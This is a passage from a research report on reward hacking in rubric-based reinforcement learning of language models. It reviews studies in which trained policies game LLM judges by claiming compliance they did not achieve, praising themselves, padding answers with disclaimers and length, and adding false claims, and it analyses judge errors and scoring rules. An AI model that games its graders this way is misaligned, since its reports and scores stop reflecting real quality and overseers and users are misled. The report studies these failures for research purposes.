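| IFEval, lenient scoring | 74.5% | 75.4% |
| MulDimIF | 51.7% | 39.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 52.9% | 62.0% |
| Arena-Hard, corrected for style | 53.1% | 55.6% |

The policy claimed far more often that it had followed instructions, but it followed them less well. Its score did not fall under IFEval's lenient scoring, which can ignore the last line of an answer. This suggests that the added text broke some instructions, for example by coming after a sentence that was supposed to end the answer.

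Rubric-ARM did better on the usual test of a judge, predicting which of two answers people prefer, than the other judges of its type that Liu and Wang tried. But training with Rubric-RM, a less accurate judge, produced a policy that claimed compliance only once in 541 answers. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers therefore did not show how well a judge would resist being gamed by a policy optimizing against it.

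One example suggests why a confident claim that an answer meets the requirements can work. The user asks for at least 15 uses of the letter p, and the two answers contain 16 and 13. Rubric-ARM chose the answer with 13 in all six trials. It judged by reading, without a program to count the letters, so such a claim could influence its verdict, though it would not change a program's count.

### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

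A judge can also make thousands of small mistakes that are harder to spot than odd phrases. To measure these mistakes, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. They trained on each set twice, changing only the judge.

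The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used for both training and testing. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that costs much more to run. Three models from different companies served as reference judges: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They graded the policy's answers with the same rubrics and instructions as the training judge, but their scores did not affect the reward. If the training judge's score rose and theirs did not, the difference had to come from how the judges applied the criteria.

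The reference judges are also language models and can be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of medical and scientific experts, using about 3,200 verdicts in each field. On macro-F1, a measure of agreement, the reference judges each scored between 79 and 82 out of 100, the strong training judge about 80, and the weak one about 75. By this measure, the weak judge was only slightly worse than some of the best models available. But the experts had graded answers by older GPT-4 models, which no one had trained to score well with GPT-4o-mini.

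### The exploitation rate

A rising reward can reflect better answers, more mistakes by the judge, or both. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked at what the policy had just gained. Every 25 training steps, they had it answer the same 300 test prompts. They called a criterion newly credited if the training judge marked it as met this time but not at the previous check. The exploitation rate is then

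(weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

The invented example below shows how it works for a single answer.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge at step 100 | Training judge at step 125 | Reference judges accepting it at step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | not met | met | 3 of 3 |
| B | 4 | not met | met | 0 of 3 |
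| C | 3 | not met | met | 1 of 3 |
| D | 3 | met | met | 0 of 3 |
| E | 2 | met | not met | 0 of 3 |

Criteria A, B and C are newly credited and have a total weight of 12. B, with a weight of 4, is the only one that all three reference judges reject, so the exploitation rate is 4/12, or 33%. Criterion D was also credited by mistake, but that mistake is an old one, so it doesn't count. The measure is conservative because it requires all three judges to reject a criterion. C doesn't count because one judge accepts it, but if a majority were enough, the rate would be 7/12, or 58%.

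The two middle columns of the results table give each judge's mistakes on answers from the untrained policy, as a share of all its verdicts. In these columns, a mistake is a verdict that differs from the majority of the reference judges.

| Training judge | Field | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | rose from 39% to 65% |
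| Weak | Science | 19.8% | 4.4% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Strong | Science | 5.5% | 2.4% | stayed at 19–28% |

The weak judge wrongly accepts 10% of medical criteria, but the exploitation rate starts at 39% because the untrained policy met few criteria, about a quarter by weight according to the reference judges. Out of 100 criteria, the judge would credit about 18 of the 25 that the policy met and 10 of the 75 that it did not. Ten of those 28 credits, or 36%, would be mistakes before any training.

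All the judges in the table wrongly accepted criteria more often than they wrongly rejected them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judge errors, describes this as the usual pattern for rubric judges. Wrong acceptances are also more dangerous in training. When a judge wrongly rejects a good sentence, the policy loses some reward and may write such sentences less often. But rewarding a poor sentence trains the policy to write more like it, which gives the judge more chances to repeat the mistake.

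The policy improved at first under the weak judge. In medicine, the reward calculated from the reference judges' verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the score the weak judge gave kept rising. The policy's HealthBench score also rose, from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450. This is the kind of over-optimization Gao and colleagues measured with learned preference models, and here a better judge largely prevented it.

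Larger policies also exploited the weak judge. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with that judge and Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These larger models wrote better answers according to the reference judges, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The rate could rise even if the policy stopped finding new tricks. As real improvements become scarce, more of the newly credited criteria come from borderline verdicts that switch back and forth, which are more likely to be wrong. The flat rates under the strong judge only partly rule out this explanation, because the policies trained with it were still improving late in training. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each combination of judge and field only once, so the exact figures could change in a repeat.

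The strong judge made far fewer mistakes, but all three reference judges still rejected roughly a fifth of the criteria it newly credited. Judges working without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the policies trained with the strong judge, which suggests a problem beyond mistaken verdicts. Strong reference judges can also be exploited. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a policy trained with judges that reasoned before giving a verdict produced answers that also fooled the stronger "gold" judge used for evaluation. In such a case, a low exploitation rate could mean that every judge was making the same mistake.

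### Which mistakes the judge makes

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. For each one, they gave GPT-5.4 the criterion and the explanations written by the training judge and the reference judges. GPT-5.4 described in one sentence what the training judge had failed to enforce, without mentioning the subject matter. They grouped these descriptions into three kinds of mistake, and a smaller model assigned each case to one of them.

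The table illustrates each kind with an invented answer to the question about bicarbonate from the start of the report.

| Mistake | Share of cases | Criterion | What the judge wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion as the whole | 36.0% | Works the patient's weight, pH, PCO2 and HCO3 into the explanation | An answer that uses only the weight and pH |
| Inferring content that the answer doesn't state | 34.6% | Explains that a partial correction comes first, to avoid overcorrection | An answer that recommends a small first dose but gives no reason |
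| Accepting a related topic or idea for the precise claim | 29.4% | Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | An answer that advises giving bicarbonate slowly and repeating the blood tests |

The most common problem, at 32.9% of all cases, was an answer that supplied only some of a criterion's required parts. The judge's instructions were to mark a criterion as met only if every part was met, except that an answer need not include every example in a list introduced by words such as "including". The judge had to grade all the criteria in one reply, but this may not have made it less accurate. When Mahmoud and colleagues had judges grade each medical criterion separately, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

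The judge may fill in a reason that an answer leaves out, such as why a doctor recommends a small first dose. A human reader might do the same, which is sensible in ordinary conversation because the doctor probably knows why. In training, however, the policy gets the same reward whether or not it explains the reason, so it has no incentive to explain. Accepting a related topic in place of a precise claim also favours answers that touch on many subjects without being exact about any. In medicine, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak judge and 2.8 times under the strong one. This is consistent with the judge rewarding breadth over precision, although longer answers can also genuinely satisfy more criteria.

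The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but both made almost the same mix of mistakes. That mix hardly changed between medicine and science or during training. The policy mostly got more credit from mistakes the judge was already making. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these mistakes reflect basic limits of checking answers against rubrics rather than blind spots of one model.

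That conclusion may be too strong, because the three kinds overlap. "Recommend a small first dose and explain why" is a compound criterion, so an answer without the explanation could belong in either of the top two rows of the table. If the model doing the sorting always puts such answers in the same row, the mix will look more stable than it is. The sorting also records which requirement the judge failed to enforce, but not which words in the answer misled it. If a judge accepted "all instructions are followed" as evidence, the error would probably appear under inferred content, with no record that the judge had relied on the policy's own claim.

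### Adding a known bias to a judge

With an ordinary judge, it is hard to tell when a policy discovers a weakness, because the judge has many and nobody has a complete list. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding one themselves. Their system, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the answer against the rubric, and the other only checks whether the answer has a particular feature. The policy is trained on

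proxy reward = clean reward + α × b

The clean reward is the rubric judge's score, from 0 to 1. The value b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and α sets the size of the bonus. α was 0.5 in the main experiments, so the feature was worth half of full marks. On the bicarbonate rubric, that would be 11 of the 22 points, more than the two essential criteria combined.

Wang and colleagues tested four biases:

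- **Lexical:** the judge rewards particular words, such as "empower" in one task or a closing "feel free" in the other.
- **Tone:** it rewards kind wishes or a reassuring, friendly closing.
- **Self-praise:** it rewards answers that commend themselves.
- **Format:** it rewards a fixed structure, such as an answer in exactly three labelled parts.

They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct, for eight runs in total. Both judges were copies of a larger Qwen model. Two of the researchers scored a sample of answers by hand to check the clean reward, and their scores differed from it by 0.095 on average.

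In six runs, the policy discovered the bias, and the proxy reward kept rising while the clean reward levelled off or fell. Wang and colleagues dated the discovery to the step at which the gap between the rewards had passed a threshold and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. The table gives that step, with the full range in brackets.

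| Dataset | Bias | Step of discovery | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

The policy did not exploit the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that it rarely wrote friendly closings in instruction-following tasks or rigid three-part answers to medical questions, so it had little chance to learn that the judge rewarded them. Longer training might have changed this, but they did not test it.

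### Why a policy finds some biases sooner than others

The odds ratio in the last column shows whether a feature tended to appear in good answers early in training. It divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. If 10% of successful answers and 20% of unsuccessful ones contain a phrase, the odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 4, so the ratio is 0.44. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both kinds of answer.

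On each dataset, the policy found biases with higher odds ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues argue that good answers often end with a friendly closing, so training reinforces the two together and the closing soon becomes common. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers, whose low clean reward partly cancelled the bonus for self-praise.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Three biases on each dataset would fall into this exact order by chance one time in 36. The ratios are also unstable. The ratio for the format bias on VerInstruct was 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60. The large difference between self-praise and the other biases is more convincing than the small differences among the rest.

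How often the policy writes something is another likely factor. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested it directly in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, using judges that checked final answers to mathematics problems rather than applying rubrics. Some of these judges accepted answers containing only "{" or "Thought process:". Before training, the researchers measured how often the policy wrote each of 14 such patterns and how often the judge accepted it. They call the product of these two rates exposure. With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 1% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time would earn a reward about 1.5 times per step.

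In the main experiments, a policy exploited the judge in 12 of 36 runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. A serious flaw in a judge may therefore do no harm for a long time if the policy almost never writes anything that triggers it. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation for the two runs without hacking. But in some runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more readily took over later.

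Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, because of how GRPO calculates advantages. In a group of eight answers to a hard problem, the answer that uses the trick may be the only one to earn a reward, which gives it an advantage of about 2.5. If seven of the eight answers to an easy problem earn a reward, each of the seven has an advantage of about 0.4. Rubric rewards give partial credit, so the difference should usually be smaller, but a trick still gains most when the other answers in its group score poorly.

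Lyu and colleagues had to add examples of the 14 patterns to an earlier stage of training to get these results, because only 19 of almost 175,000 answers from the original policy contained any of them. Flattery and vague statements are much more common in ordinary writing than a lone bracket, so a policy trained on a rubric would not need such examples to start producing them.

To exploit a bias in the judge, the policy must both discover it and be able to produce the rewarded feature reliably. In CHERRL, most biases spread quickly once the policy had discovered them, but the three-part format spread slowly. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded 66% of the time for the format and 95% to 100% of the time for the other three. Changing the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 did not affect how fast the format spread, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%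 of answers in every case. A larger bonus did lead to earlier discovery. On HealthBench, the policy found the lexical bias at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0.

Self-praise was the last bias the policy discovered on both datasets, whereas Huang and colleagues reported hacking mainly in their first stages of training. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since a stage can last many steps. Huang and colleagues also used a larger model and much broader criteria, and nobody knows how large a bonus their judge in effect gave self-praise.

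### What hacking costs the model

CHERRL's runs differ only in the added bias, so they also show how much ability a policy loses by exploiting that bias. Wang and colleagues compared each hacked policy with one trained on the clean reward alone. For the VerInstruct runs, they used IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Training | IFBench score after VerInstruct | HealthBench score after HealthBench |
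|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean reward | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Lexical bias | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Format bias | 27.3 | no hacking |
| Tone bias | no hacking | 43.2 |
| Self-praise bias | 23.7 | 36.1 |

All the hacked policies did worse than the one trained on the clean reward, and on IFBench they also did worse than the untrained model. On HealthBench, the policies with lexical and tone biases kept some of their gains, while the self-praising policy lost more than training on the clean reward would have added. Real biases may do less harm, since few judges are likely to give half the maximum score for a single phrase, or they may do more, because an ordinary judge has many biases and a policy can exploit several at once.

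A general chat test can miss this damage. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained on the clean reward and 10.3 for the untrained model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model judging Arena-Hard also favors the habits this policy learned. The self-praising policy trained on HealthBench, however, scored below both of its comparison models. The VerInstruct result is similar to that of Liu and Wang's policy, which gained nine points on Arena-Hard while getting worse at following instructions.

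## What goes wrong when the judge applies the rubric correctly?

A rubric that leaves out part of what makes an answer good can reward a poor one even when the judge makes no mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in policies trained with the strong judge by having the three reference judges compare answers both with and without access to the rubric.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

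For each of 500 medical prompts, the judges compared an answer from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training with one from after the full run. They preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't.

The rubric-free judges saw only the question and the two answers, presented in both orders so that position could not decide the result. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and then gave an overall rating. The table shows the average ratings.

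| Dimension | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. Each judge on its own also preferred the untrained model, on 68% to 73% of prompts.

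Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the verdicts with and without the rubric on each prompt. On the 432 prompts without ties, the two verdicts agreed only 28% of the time. Unrelated verdicts with the same overall preferences would agree about 27% of the time, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.02. A win under the rubric gave almost no information about which answer the same judges would choose without it.

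A separate evaluation covered all four training runs. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. (The table shows the same strong-judge run, with a fall of 1.02.) In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. Using the strong judge instead of the weak one removed more than half of the loss in medicine and about four-fifths in science. Even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons on overall quality.

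### What a rubric can list

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the remaining loss comes from what rubrics contain. A rubric writer can list what a good answer should include, but not all the ways an answer can go wrong. For a question about a drug dose, the rubric might ask for a formula, a dose and a reason for caution, but it can't list every possible wrong number, invented interaction or needless paragraph.

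A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts by what the judge has to check. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. HealthBench, whose criteria were written by physicians, is more balanced at 76.1% and 22.5%, partly because it includes items that deduct points. The table shows how often answers met each kind of criterion in the 500 rubrics before and after training with the strong judge. The last two rows are absence criteria.

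| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement, such as a particular medical fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list, such as at least three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Clear style or presentation | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| No false statements or contradictions | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
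| No instance of a particular fault, such as invented eligibility rules | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Overall, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

A model can earn this credit in several ways without improving its answer. An answer that lists twelve symptoms, four of them wrong, still satisfies a criterion that asks for at least three. A stock line telling the reader to consult a healthcare provider fits at the end of almost any medical answer. Headings and bullet points can make an answer look clear enough to satisfy a criterion about communication. There is less sign of this in the results, since style criteria improved by only 5.7 points.

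Multiplying each change by its weight shows how much it contributed to the 13.5-point rise in the total score. Disclaimers supplied about 2.9 points, more than a fifth of the gain, though they carried only a twelfth of the weight. The policy also committed more of the faults that rubrics named, but this lowered its score by only about 0.3 points. Specific statements supplied the largest share, about 6.2 points, and many of them were probably facts that a reader would want, so the policy seems to have learned to add both useful content and padding.

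Yes/no scoring also encourages guessing. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that an answer gets zero whether it addresses a criterion wrongly or not at all. If a statement has a 30% chance of being right, including it earns the policy 30% of the criterion's weight on average, while leaving it out earns nothing.

A criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" should discourage this, but it is also a yes/no item, so one false claim loses all the credit and more false claims bring no further penalty. Before training, answers met only about a third of such criteria, so many could add false claims without losing credit. Detecting a false claim also requires medical knowledge, whereas the judge can check for a disclaimer just by reading the answer.

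### Longer answers, more false claims

During the strong-judge run, the average medical answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues counted the factual claims in answers to 200 of the prompts at eight points in training. Both the total number of claims and the number of false claims rose.

They then tested whether these changes went together with the rubric score. They subtracted each prompt's average and looked at how its answers changed during training, because hard questions produce both low scores and many errors, which would distort a comparison that pooled all the answers. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), to make more claims (0.44) and to make more false claims (0.20). Meeting absence criteria had no relationship with length.

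However, the correlation between presence criteria and the *share* of claims that were false was close to zero. The rubric-free judges were instructed to rate factual correctness by the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more. If a tenth of a model's claims are false, an answer with 20 claims contains two errors and an answer with 50 contains five, so the rating could drop from 5 to 1 with no change in the error rate. A patient who reads five false claims is still worse off than one who reads two, but the drop alone doesn't show that training made the model less reliable per claim.

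The same policy did less badly on HealthBench's prompts, where its overall rating fell by only 0.24, with completeness up by 0.84 and factual correctness down by 0.42. Length may also explain this difference, since the answers grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. HealthBench's more balanced rubrics can't account for the smaller fall, because the policy did not train on them and the rubric-free judges did not see them, although Mahmoud and colleagues describe the weaker pattern as consistent with that balance.

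Rubric scores can rise with length even without training. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. Both models scored higher as their median answers grew, from about 500 characters to 1,900 for one and from about 800 to 2,500 for the other. The detailed answers may well have been more useful to a clinician, but a policy that learned only to write at length would earn some of the same points.

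More recent results suggest that rubric training need not reduce accuracy. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a 31-billion-parameter medical model whose training included a rubric stage. On the hardest HealthBench prompts, its completeness score rose by 24.4 points and its communication score fell by 3.2, much as in Mahmoud and colleagues' results, but its accuracy score rose by 9.1. The two results are not directly comparable, because the model's training also included other methods and its accuracy score comes from physicians' criteria rather than a count of false claims.

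### How far to trust the rubric-free judges

The reversal shows that the trained answers are worse only if the rubric-free judges are right about quality. These judges were instructed to rate conciseness and relevance before giving an overall score, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable view of medical advice, but a judge without this instruction might have scored the long answers higher. The medical and scientific experts in the study checked verdicts on single criteria, not choices between whole answers. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, human experts did compare whole research plans, and they preferred the rubric-trained model.

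Evidence on whether judges favour longer answers is mixed. Wolfe notes that they tend to, which would make the preference for the untrained model more striking. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges, but the result comes from a single pairwise test, and the paper warns against generalizing from it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. It trained Qwen3-4B with rubric rewards in four fields, three times in each, and had two rubric-free judges compare the trained models' answers with the untrained model's. The judges' instructions also mentioned unnecessary length. The table shows how often the untrained model won, excluding ties and cases where a judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers.

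| Field | Judge: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Judge: GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The medical result supports the finding of Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained each configuration only once. In science, the two judges reached opposite conclusions about the same answers. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them, apparently because it rated the added completeness as worth the length, while GPT-5.6-luna did not. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked separately for repetition and unhelpful material, the trained answers it had preferred passed at most 1% of the time, compared with 35–42% for the untrained model's. Neither judge is plainly mistaken, since a researcher surveying a field may want a longer answer than a student with one question.

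The writing result is harder to fit with the proposed mechanism. The writing rubrics contained only positively weighted criteria, about 30 per prompt, yet both judges strongly preferred the trained model. The science rubrics included negative weights, and GPT-5.6-luna still preferred the untrained model. A criterion with a positive weight can reward avoiding a fault rather than including something, but a long list of things to include still doesn't seem to damage every kind of answer.

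Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the mechanism is correlational. Subtracting each prompt's average removes differences in difficulty between prompts, but not the effect of training time. Length, claims and presence scores all rose during training, so they would correlate even if none of them caused the others. Testing for causation would require changing the balance of the rubric and training again. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers a rival explanation, that the damage comes mainly from adding up scores across criteria rather than from missing criteria.

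### Would more negative criteria help?

When a rubric covers too few faults, adding criteria that penalize them may not help. Gunjal and colleagues trained one policy with complete rubrics and another with these "pitfall" criteria removed, and both scored 37.2% on HealthBench.

They suggest that a language model struggles to write useful pitfall criteria because it has to anticipate the policy's most common or serious mistakes, which often takes human intuition and expertise. If no answer in a group makes the predicted mistake, explicit aggregation gives every answer the same credit for avoiding it, so the criterion doesn't change the advantages in GRPO.

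The test can't show that penalties for faults are useless in general. The HealthBench score is based mostly on presence criteria, so it might barely change if a policy stopped making false claims. In addition, many pitfalls in Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset penalize omissions, as the one in the bicarbonate rubric does. If the pitfalls in this test were similar, removing them took away few real absence criteria.

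Negative criteria may work better where mistakes are easier to predict. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on negative criteria (pitfalls) alone gave an average accuracy of 71.97%, compared with 71.39% for positive suggestions alone and 72.53% for all the types of criteria together. However, the differences are small, and the method credits individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

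*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried several changes for medical advice and measured how appropriate the answers were, using physicians' criteria kept out of training. One criterion, for example, was whether an answer clearly states that the user needs emergency care. The model scored 54.1 before training and 26.0 after ordinary rubric training.

| Change to the training | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
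| None | 26.0 |
| More weight on critical criteria, none on formatting or duplicates, and a penalty for needless tests | 25.3 |
| A lower length limit, which made answers 42% shorter | 27.1 |
| One added criterion: answer what the user asked, stay in scope and suit the user | 34.2 |

Penalizing a fault chosen in advance did not help, even when combined with better weights. Shorter answers did not help either, so length itself is probably not the main harm. The general criterion recovered about 8 of the 28 lost points, perhaps because it covers faults that nobody listed. But it also covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, which makes the improvement less surprising. The training judge also applied it unreliably. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated 52% of the judge's failing verdicts on this criterion as unwarranted, in a sample drawn from the untrained model's answers.

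Zhu and colleagues penalize errors without having to predict them. For each criterion, their judge gives +1 if the response gets it right, 0 if the response doesn't address it, and −1 if the response gets it wrong. A statement with a 30% chance of being right therefore loses 0.4 points on average, and guessing raises the expected score only when the chance is above one half. When they switched from yes/no scoring to this scheme with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average on six medical benchmarks rose from 49.3 to 51.5, and the score on the hardest HealthBench prompts rose from 32.7 to 36.4. These figures come from one training run each. The scheme penalizes an error only when it concerns something the rubric mentions, so Zhu and colleagues add two general criteria to every rubric, one for factual correctness and one for whether the response is appropriate.

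## Why can easy criteria make up for a missed important one?

On the bicarbonate rubric, an answer that never recommends a dose but meets every other positive criterion scores 17/22, or 0.77. An answer that gives only the right formula and the right dose scores 10/22, or 0.45. A doctor could act on the short answer but not on the long one. The rubric lists the dose as essential, and the judge can mark every line correctly, but because the points are added up, points for explanation make up for the missing dose.

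Raising the weight on the dose would fix this only if the increase were large. If the dose had weight w and the other weights stayed the same, the long answer would score 17/(17 + w) and the short one (5 + w)/(17 + w). The short answer would score higher only if w were above 12, more than twice the dose's actual weight of 5.

### Compensatory and conjunctive rules in exams

Exam designers call a scoring rule compensatory if strength in one part can offset weakness in another, and conjunctive if a candidate must pass every part. The Uniform Bar Examination for American lawyers is compensatory. It combines multiple-choice questions, essays and practical tasks into one total, so good essays can make up for a weak multiple-choice score. The American exam for certified public accountants is conjunctive, because candidates must pass each of its four sections. The British driving test mixes the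 two rules. A learner can make up to 15 minor faults and still pass, but fails for a single serious or dangerous one.

Compensatory rules suit skills that can substitute for one another, while conjunctive rules, which require a pass on every part, suit skills whose absence could do harm. When scores are added up, a lucky result on one part tends to offset an unlucky one on another, but conjunctive rules magnify measurement error. If a competent candidate has a 95% chance of passing each of ten parts, and the results are independent, the chance of passing all ten is only about 60%. A reward that requires an answer to meet all ten criteria is just as sensitive to a judge's mistakes.

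Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, train a model to answer questions about images. The reward is zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise it is a weighted sum. On the bicarbonate rubric, this rule would give 0 to the answer that omits the dose and leave the short answer at 0.45. The trained models beat models rewarded only for checkable final answers by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 benchmarks, but the method also changed several other things, so these results don't show how much the rule itself helped. *RUBAS* (2026), a rubric reward for agent safety, is less strict, because breaking a non-negotiable criterion brings a penalty score for only one dimension of the rubric, not for the whole answer.

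A strict rule can also leave a model with nothing to learn from. If every answer in a GRPO group fails an essential criterion, all the rewards are zero, so the advantages are too.

### Why training favours the easy points

With a weighted sum, the average reward is

(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where pⱼ is the chance that the policy's answer meets criterion j. Raising any pⱼ by a given amount increases the reward in proportion to wⱼ, no matter how hard the improvement was to achieve. A medical rubric might give the same weight to a correct decision about emergency care and a reminder to drink water. The policy can add the reminder to almost any answer, whereas the decision takes clinical reasoning that it may not have.

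GRPO strengthens this preference. If all the answers in a group miss the emergency decision, that criterion doesn't affect their relative scores, and the easy criteria alone determine which answers training reinforces.

Long checklists make the problem worse. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with equal weights in which an answer that gets the capital of France wrong outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. In another example, three overlapping criteria reward the same recommendation three times. To address this, Yang, Pan and colleagues ask a language model which criterion in each pair matters more, then calculate weights that fit its choices. They ask about each pair in both orders, so a rubric with 30 criteria takes 870 queries. They report that these weights rank answers more accurately and train better policies.

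Even carefully chosen weights may not have the intended effect when a judge gives graded scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that two criteria with equal weights can contribute unequally to the reward, even if the judge always tells met from unmet correctly. Suppose a judge scores one criterion 0.9 when it is met and 0.1 when it is not, but scores another 0.6 and 0.4. With equal weights, meeting the first adds four times as much reward as meeting the second.

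### Higher coverage, worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, measured how compensation affects a trained model. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with a weighted sum, then tested it on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the usual score, based on criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' criteria kept out of training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both.

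Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for that conversation, one of which was not to bury an emergency referral in verbose text. In another case, it wrote 2,165 characters before first saying to call 911.

In a repeat of the experiment that saved the model every 50 steps, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50 and to 23.8 by step 300. Because appropriateness showed no early improvement, the pattern looks more like reward hacking from the start than over-optimization.

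The measured fall in appropriateness depends on the judge. It was 28 points according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19 according to GPT-5.6-luna, and only 8 according to a model from the same family as the training judge. That last model often accepted answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected, possibly because the answers contained the key decision but buried it. In a separate check, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' verdicts almost as well as the average physician did, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.65 for the physician.

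### Editing answers to expose the incentive

The researchers could see the problem in the reward before training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. The table compares the weighted sum with two other ways of using the same criteria. With grouping, an answer earns credit for a set of related criteria only if it meets all of them. With implicit aggregation, an answer gets a single grade based on the whole checklist.

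| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped | Single grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the checklist without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| Mention only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 |
| Satisfy part of a criterion | +2.2 | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

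The paraphrases show that score changes of about a point mean little. Under the weighted sum, an answer could lose its most important recommendation, name one more item, and still score much higher. Grouping the criteria removed the gain from naming the extra item.

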